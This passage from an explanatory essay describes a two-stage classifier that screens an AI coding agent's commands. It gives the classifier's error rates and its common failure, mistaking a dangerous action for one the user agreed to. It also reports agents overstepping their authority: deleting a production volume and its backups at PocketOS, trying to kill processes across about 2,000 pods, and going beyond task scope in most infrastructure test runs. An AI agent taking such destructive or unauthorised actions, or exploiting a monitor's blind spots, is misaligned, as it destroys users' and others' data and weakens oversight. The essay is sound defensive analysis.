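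The classifier's input consists of the user's messages and the commands the agent proposes to run. It excludes the agent's commentary so that the agent's justification for an action doesn't influence the classification. The classifier must determine whether the action could do serious damage and whether the user authorised it. An action the agent chose on its own initiative counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, even if it helps with the user's goal.

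The check has two stages. A quick first pass errs on the side of blocking, and a slower pass with step-by-step reasoning reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal work, and misses on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
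| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% |

If five commands in 1,000 are dangerous, these rates mean about four needless blocks and about one dangerous command that gets through. The miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. If the 52 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The miss rate also depends on the kind of work. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a miss rate of 81 percent on requests they had deliberately made ambiguous.

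In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. The cleaning robot could make the same mistake if its owner says "clear the desk" when she has forgotten that her drawing is on it.

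The classifier did much better than people on the dangerous commands from the study with paid testers, blocking 937 of the 1,053, or 89 percent. The testers refused only six of the commands it allowed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the total to just under 90 percent. Anthropic was evaluating its own product on commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

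The classifier is especially likely to block changes to things the agent did not create. Its default rules block changes to shared resources and to jobs that somebody else started. In one example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The classifier would block this because the job might belong to someone else. It would also block an agent told to "clean up old branches" from deleting branches on the shared server, since the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

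This also protects owners the system has no record of, like the visitor who left the scarf, because the agent needs permission before it touches a shared object of unknown origin.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in. This reserves people's limited attention for sessions where something seems to be going wrong.

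### Rooms and file systems

A rule based on who created an object is practical in software because computers keep records of authorship. A version control system, which stores a project's history, records who made each change and when, while a living room has no record of who drew on a napkin. But an agent can't determine from authorship alone whether anyone still wants the object. For example, a branch under the name of an employee who left two years ago may be unneeded, or it may contain the only copy of her unfinished work.

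Logs also make mistakes easier to learn from. Unlike a missing scarf, a missing file can often be traced to the command that deleted it, even if the loss is reported months later.

Software's largest advantage is that it can keep copies. If $b$ is the probability that no usable copy survives, the expected loss from deleting something becomes $pLb$. Suppose a database has a 2 percent chance of being in use and its loss would cost 100,000 dollars. Deleting it has an expected loss of 2,000 dollars with no backup, and 20 dollars with a backup that fails 1 percent of the time. Storage is also cheap, so setting data aside usually costs far less than deleting it by mistake. Anthropic relies on such copies when it lets the agent edit files inside a project without consulting the classifier, since the user can review those edits through version control.

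A backup helps only if the same mistake can't destroy it. At PocketOS, the recent backups were on the volume that the agent deleted, so $b$ was close to 1 for the last three months of data. Grigorev's snapshots disappeared along with the database. He has since added protection against deletion and regularly tests whether he can restore the database. A backup that the agent has no permission to delete would be safer still.

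Software agents can also do far more damage than the cleaning robot before anybody looks, because the robot handles only one object at a time. In an incident inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are groups of running programs. At 40 objects a day, the robot would need 50 days to throw away that many things. A question the next morning limits the robot's losses to what it threw away in one evening, but at PocketOS the question would have come after everything was gone.

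One software action can also affect many things that the user never mentioned. Changing a shared traffic setting can affect every service that uses it, whereas throwing away a phone doesn't affect the lamp beside it. In the tests by Ji, Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded the proper scope in 60 percent of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77 percent on infrastructure tasks, compared with at most 38 percent on other kinds of task.

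Backups help only if someone notices the loss before they expire. Suppose a company keeps backups for 30 days, and an agent empties a file that the accounts department opens once every 90 days. If the deletion is equally likely to happen on any day, the chance that someone opens the file before the last good copy expires is only one in three.
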